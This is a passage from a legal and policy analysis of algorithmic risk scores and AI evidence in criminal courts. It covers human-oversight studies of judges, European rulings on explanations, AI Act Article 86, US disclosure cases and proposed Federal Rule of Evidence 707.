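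Green also thinks rules requiring human oversight do harm, because they make faulty tools look safe. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who may have had little chance of spotting the fault. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the tool.

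*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They rated an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human's. This gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among black liberals. An agency could therefore gain most of the public approval that comes with human review while giving its officials almost no time for that review.

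The field evidence only partly supports Green's claim about competence. Most judges in the bail study overrode the algorithm badly, and seeing the scores did not measurably improve the decisions of the judge in Dane County. But according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, following every recommendation there would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. In that court, a rule that left the decision to the judge was better than automation, although the judge might have done just as well without the tool.

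The remedy also depends on whether officials more often rely too heavily on their tools or ignore them. A warning about automation bias would not help Pennsylvania's judges, who ignored their tool, and might further discourage public defenders from using software that could help their clients. Green's demand for evidence avoids this problem because an agency would have to find out how its officials behave before deciding what to correct.

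### Designs of the human role that researchers have tested

Courts have tested only a few ways of combining people and programs. Dane County compared showing a score with hiding it, and a policy change in Kentucky made it possible to compare a score alone with a score plus a recommendation. Pennsylvania tried prompting judges to seek more information, with little success.

According to Lumbroso, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that asking people to decide before they see the advice reduced over-reliance in the laboratory, but that people preferred and trusted designs that did not require this. Judges might resist deciding first for the same reason. None of the court studies described here tested this approach, or whether officials are more careful when they must give a reason for agreeing with the advice as well as for overriding it.

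A bigger gap is that the tools in Dane County and Kentucky were points scores, so those studies cannot show how judges would treat advice from an opaque model such as a neural network. The random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board is a rare case of an opaque model in use. In a 2017 evaluation, the criminologist Richard Berk found that its forecasts changed which prisoners the board released but not how many, and that rearrests appeared to fall. But the board did not assign forecasts at random, so other changes might account for some of the improvement.

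### A trial that would settle the matter

A better trial would assign each judge to one of four conditions: no advice, a readable score, an opaque score, or an opaque score with an explanation that had passed tests of faithfulness. Assigning judges instead of cases would prevent them from applying what they learned in one condition to another. In each group that received advice, half the judges could write a provisional decision before seeing it. The researchers would compare new arrests, missed court dates and unnecessary detention across the groups, and report overrides by race.

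A trial would have to be much larger than Dane County's to detect a fall in new arrests from 30 to 27 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall requires about 3,500 released defendants in each group, five times as many as Dane County's interim results provide. Assigning judges to the groups, rather than individual defendants, would raise that number further, because decisions by the same judge tend to be similar.

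Researchers can rarely tell from a real case whether a particular score was wrong, so the same judges should also work through simulated files. Researchers could plant errors in some of these files, such as another person's conviction or a faulty weight that penalises people for having no record. They would then count how many errors the judges caught and how many correct scores they rejected. Judges might catch most of the misattributed convictions but few of the faulty weights. If so, human review would protect defendants from mistakes in their files but not from mistakes in the model.

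The trial should continue for several years because the way judges use a new score may change. They may study it carefully at first and later stop looking at it, as they appear to have done in Virginia, or they may come to trust it and stop reading the case file.

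## What must an accused person be told?

A defendant cannot see whether the judge read the case file or looked only at the score. The defendant learns about the decision from the judge's stated reasons and from what prosecutors must disclose. Courts developed most of the law on stated reasons and disclosure for human judges and witnesses.

### Why judges must give reasons

In Europe, the right to a fair trial requires courts to give reasons for their decisions. The European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice have read this duty into Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, though neither article mentions reasons. Reasons show the parties that the judge heard their arguments, and help them decide whether to appeal. They also restrain judges, who know that a higher court and the public may examine what they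 write. Since many judges are unelected, written reasons also help show that a ruling rests on law instead of personal preference.

At a minimum, a court must answer the arguments that could decide the case, but it does not have to answer every argument. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant facing eviction argued that the landlord had sued too late. The Spanish appeal court never mentioned the point, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the argument, if correct, would have ended the case. Otherwise judges can be brief, and they can sometimes adopt a lower court's reasoning. The European duty is also formal, meaning that a court must give reasons but they do not have to be correct. Brazilian and Mexican law require more than this European minimum.

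Juries in several European countries convict people without explaining why. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this in principle, as long as other safeguards let the accused understand the verdict. Taxquet had stood trial with several others for the murder of a politician. The jury answered 32 yes-or-no questions, only four of which concerned him, and the answers did not show which evidence had persuaded the jury. The Court found that his trial had been unfair. More specific questions might have been enough, because an accused who hears all the evidence and knows what the jury accepted can usually work out the reasons for the verdict. A defendant scored by an opaque model has no comparable way to work out how the model produced the score.

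Suppose a court detains the 22-year-old because the toy network gave a risk of 0.73. If the defence argues that one of the two arrests belongs to somebody else, the judge has to respond, because that could decide the case. But the defence probably won't raise a fault in the weights, since it doesn't know them, so the judge won't have to address it. The duty to state reasons depends on the parties to raise arguments, and opacity can stop them from doing so.

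European case law on the duty also doesn't specify whether judges must disclose that they used a program. A judge can easily say which tool they consulted, at what stage and for what purpose, without understanding its statistics. It is harder to report how much the score swayed them, as the experiment with identical stockings suggests. But a defendant who knows that a score exists can at least ask to see it.

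### A European ruling on self-learning systems

The Court of Justice considered opaque models in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), which began when a Belgian human-rights group challenged rules on airline passenger records. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking details to police units, which check them against databases, such as lists of wanted people, and against criteria designed to pick out unknown suspects in terrorism and serious crime. An officer must review each match before the authorities act on it. In 2018 and 2019, at least five in every six people flagged by the automated comparison turned out on review to be false matches.

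The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly, ruling out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. It relied partly on the directive's requirement that the criteria be "pre-determined". It also reasoned that, because such systems are opaque, nobody might be able to tell why a program had produced a match. The officer's review could then become pointless, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy in court, especially when challenging the program as discriminatory.

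The argument from the wording covers only systems that keep changing, because a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training has, in a sense, pre-determined criteria, even though nobody can state them. The argument from opacity applies to fixed networks as well. It also directly challenges the view that an opaque system is acceptable as long as a person decides, because the Court thought that the reviewing officer, too, would need to know the reason for a match.

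Under the ruling, the authorities can at first keep the exact criteria secret, but they must let the passenger understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is under threat. Loomis's case would fall short of this standard, because he saw his answers and his scores, but neither he nor the Wisconsin justices saw the weights.

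The judgment interprets one directive about air travel, so it does not ban neural networks from criminal justice. But the right to an effective remedy applies across EU law, so a defendant could argue that a police risk score nobody can explain creates the same problem.

### What a meaningful explanation contains

The Court was more specific in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, resisted giving details, citing trade secrets.

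The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible to a layperson. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the rule by explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

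That is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the 22-year-old what the risk would have been with one arrest fewer. Publishing all the toy network's weights would not count. A points score printed on a card might count if it came with a sentence on what each item means, so the ruling does not force a choice between interpretable models and explanations from outside. But it requires the explanation to describe what the system actually did, which a rough imitation of the model may not do.

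The Court rejected any general rule that trade secrecy defeats the request. A company that objects must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The customer may still not see everything, but the authority or court decides what to withhold, not the company.

A defendant can't simply invoke this ruling, because the GDPR does not cover police, prosecutors or criminal courts when they process data to deal with crime. That processing falls under the Law Enforcement Directive, whose right of access does not expressly cover the logic of automated decisions. The directive's preamble refers to a right to an explanation, but the preamble is not binding. Even if the GDPR applied, its right to an explanation is generally understood to cover only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it would not normally apply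 when a judge consults a score and then decides.

*SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), another credit case, weakens the second obstacle. The Court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly", even if the lender has the final say. If courts read the Law Enforcement Directive in the same way, officials who nearly always follow a risk score could not avoid the directive's safeguards by calling the score advice.

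### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act was written to cover systems that advise as well as those that decide alone. It applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. A person affected by such a decision can ask the deployer (the organisation or official using the system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

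Neither item explains how the model reached its output. A parole board could reply that it had considered a high risk score, the seriousness of the offence and the prisoner's conduct. The prisoner would learn that the score mattered, which European case law on reasons doesn't clearly guarantee, but wouldn't learn which facts had raised it. A court might decide that an explanation without those facts isn't meaningful, particularly after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

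The right also has gaps in criminal matters. EU or national law can restrict it, for example to protect an investigation. A face match that leads police to watch someone might not count as a decision until they make an arrest. Besides police risk tools, the list of high-risk systems includes programs that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, but it excludes purely administrative uses. It is unclear whether the list covers programs that retrieve precedents or assign cases to judges. Providers can sometimes exempt a listed system by declaring that it poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people.

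Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, along with the oversight duties in Article 14, to 2 December 2027. A defendant who invoked Article 86 before then would probably be told that no system yet qualifies as high-risk. For tools that public authorities already use, defendants could have to wait until August 2030.

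Article 50 of the EU AI Act may not require courts to disclose that a chatbot drafted a judgment. It requires deployers to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A judge who signs a chatbot's draft would claim this exception, and it is uncertain whether checking only the spelling would count as review.

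### Source code and error rates in American courts

American defendants have mostly sought disclosure of evidence rather than reasons for a ruling. A leading case on DNA software is *State v. Pickett*, decided by a New Jersey appeals court in 2021. Prosecutors used TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixtures, to link Corey Pickett to a handgun and a ski mask found after a fatal shooting. The defence wanted its own experts to examine the source code. TrueAllele's developer said the code was a trade secret and offered only a restricted inspection, in which an expert could read it and take handwritten notes. Reading the code's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half working years.

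The court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which stops the experts from passing the code to competitors. The disclosure included records of testing, bug reports and changes to the program. The court thought that studies showing the program worked were no substitute for examining the code, because outsiders had found faults in other DNA programs only after reading their code. The defence must first show a particular need, and judges weigh how specific the request is, what experts say in support of it, and whether a protective order can protect the company.

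Other courts have not required disclosure. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the code of the same program because the defendant had not shown why he needed the code to test the results. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction although the defence never saw the code. The program's inventor had testified, and the defence could question him.

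Source code is useful for a DNA program because people wrote its rules. A neural network's code mainly specifies how to multiply and add. What the network learned is in its weights, and even an expert can tell little from them. A defendant matched by face recognition therefore has more use for test results and a chance to run the program.

The 2023 ruling in Francisco Arteaga's case reflects this. The court ordered disclosure of material his lawyers had sought, including the software's rates of false and missed matches and how the testers had calculated them. Investigators had first sent an image to a New Jersey intelligence centre, which found no match. They then sent footage to the New York police, where a detective picked a still image and matched it to Arteaga. The choice of image and database could matter as much as the network's weights, and a lawyer can question those choices without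 any mathematics.

In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court upheld a conviction for selling cocaine even though prosecutors had not given the defence photographs of the other people suggested by the face-matching software. The court said that Lynch, who had never seen the photographs, could not show that they would have helped him because he could not show that the people in them resembled him. Requiring the defence to prove the value of undisclosed evidence works badly when only the prosecution has that evidence, which is a good reason for prosecutors to disclose the full list of candidates routinely.

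### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

These disputes begin when one side knows that a program produced the evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 702's reliability test for expert testimony extends to any AI the expert relies on, but it may not apply when nobody testifies as an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who reports a face match but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Jesse Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules for federal courts.

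The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would have applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. A court could have admitted this evidence only if it met the standards of Rule 702, which cover its helpfulness, the data behind it, the reliability of the method and how the method was applied. Simple scientific instruments would have been exempt.

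The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard witnesses in January 2026 (*Hearing on Proposed Amendments*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association were among those who told the committee that lawyers already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department, however, thought that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

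People who wanted more protection for defendants feared that setting conditions for AI evidence without an expert would encourage lawyers to leave the expert out. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth was right that a rule with conditions is stricter than no rule. But an expert, unlike a printout, can answer questions under oath, so critics also had reason to ask for an expert every time.

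In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule in response. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

The draft's explanatory note says a court should usually find that a system nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. Tested accuracy can thus take the place of an explanation. Evidence from a face-matching network with good test results could be admitted, while evidence from a new network with no track record probably could not.

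According to the note, judges should also ask:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances
- whether testers independent of the developer, and the opposing party, have access to it
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why it works, comparable to what a human expert would disclose

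This would be a substantial list for an accused person. For instance, testing a system on passport photographs would not be similar enough to matching a face from a dim security camera. But the draft covers only evidence at trial, and the federal evidence rules do not apply to bail or sentencing hearings. It would therefore have changed nothing for a defendant in Loomis's position in a federal court. It would also not cover a face match that police used to find a suspect but that was never presented to the jury.

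The committee did not send the new draft out for comment. Furman reported to the judiciary's standing committee, which met on 3 and 4 June, that experts in technology and law should examine the rule first and help decide whether it was needed. Federal rulemaking is slow, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for over three years.

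The committee's next meeting was scheduled for 15 October in Boston, according to a notice on the procurement site Govly (2026). A symposium on whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on faked evidence were necessary at all was to accompany it, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. It is unclear what the committee decided there, but there is no sign that the rule moved forward. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes a process that has stalled amid objections from lawyers and judges.

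The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. In an article whose abstract appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The hearsay rule would generally stop the officer from repeating a neighbour's conclusion to the same effect.

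Furman's committee thought hearsay rules were a poor fit for programs, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Yet courts exclude hearsay largely because the speaker isn't there to answer questions, so the same fact could support Bellin's proposal. The harder problem is that hearsay exceptions rely on reasons to trust people, such as the belief that someone who thinks they are dying will not lie. Some exceptions, like the one for routine business records, might adapt well to software. Others have no obvious equivalent, and for those a judge would again have to ask how often the program is right.

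### Explanations and the decision to appeal

One purpose of giving reasons is to help people decide whether to appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested how explanations affect that decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports that they asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked. Another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Everyone answered on seven-point scales:

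| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are sizeable changes, but people given an explanation only moved from distrusting the process to being roughly neutral about its reliability (the midpoint of the seven-point scale is 4), and on average they still leaned towards appealing. The participants were also only imagining a loss, whereas someone facing two years in prison might be harder to satisfy.

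The researchers attribute most of the effect to a sense of fair treatment. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect, and an explanation can be a sincere way to do so. But people can also feel respected by a wrong explanation, as Babic and Cohen's prisoner might have when the clerk told him about the diploma. The reported figures do not measure whether participants understood the explanations, or whether those with good grounds for an appeal noticed them.

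A fall in appeals could therefore mean opposite things. Suppose 1,000 people receive rulings, 200 of which contain an error that an appeal would correct:

| Situation | Appeals against the 200 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 800 right rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Explanations that inform | 180 | 270 | 450 |
| Explanations that only reassure | 90 | 360 | 450 |

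Both kinds of explanation cut appeals by a quarter. But 60 more people challenge a wrong ruling when given the informative kind, and 30 fewer do when given the reassuring kind. A court that counted only total appeals would see the same improvement from both.

An experiment could test whether an explanation informs people or only discourages them from appealing. Researchers would plant an error, such as somebody else's conviction, in half the rulings and give participants a file in which they could find it. An explanation that informs people should make them more likely to appeal when the ruling depends on the error and less likely when it doesn't. If appeals fell equally in both groups, the explanation would be discouraging people with good grounds as much as people without them.
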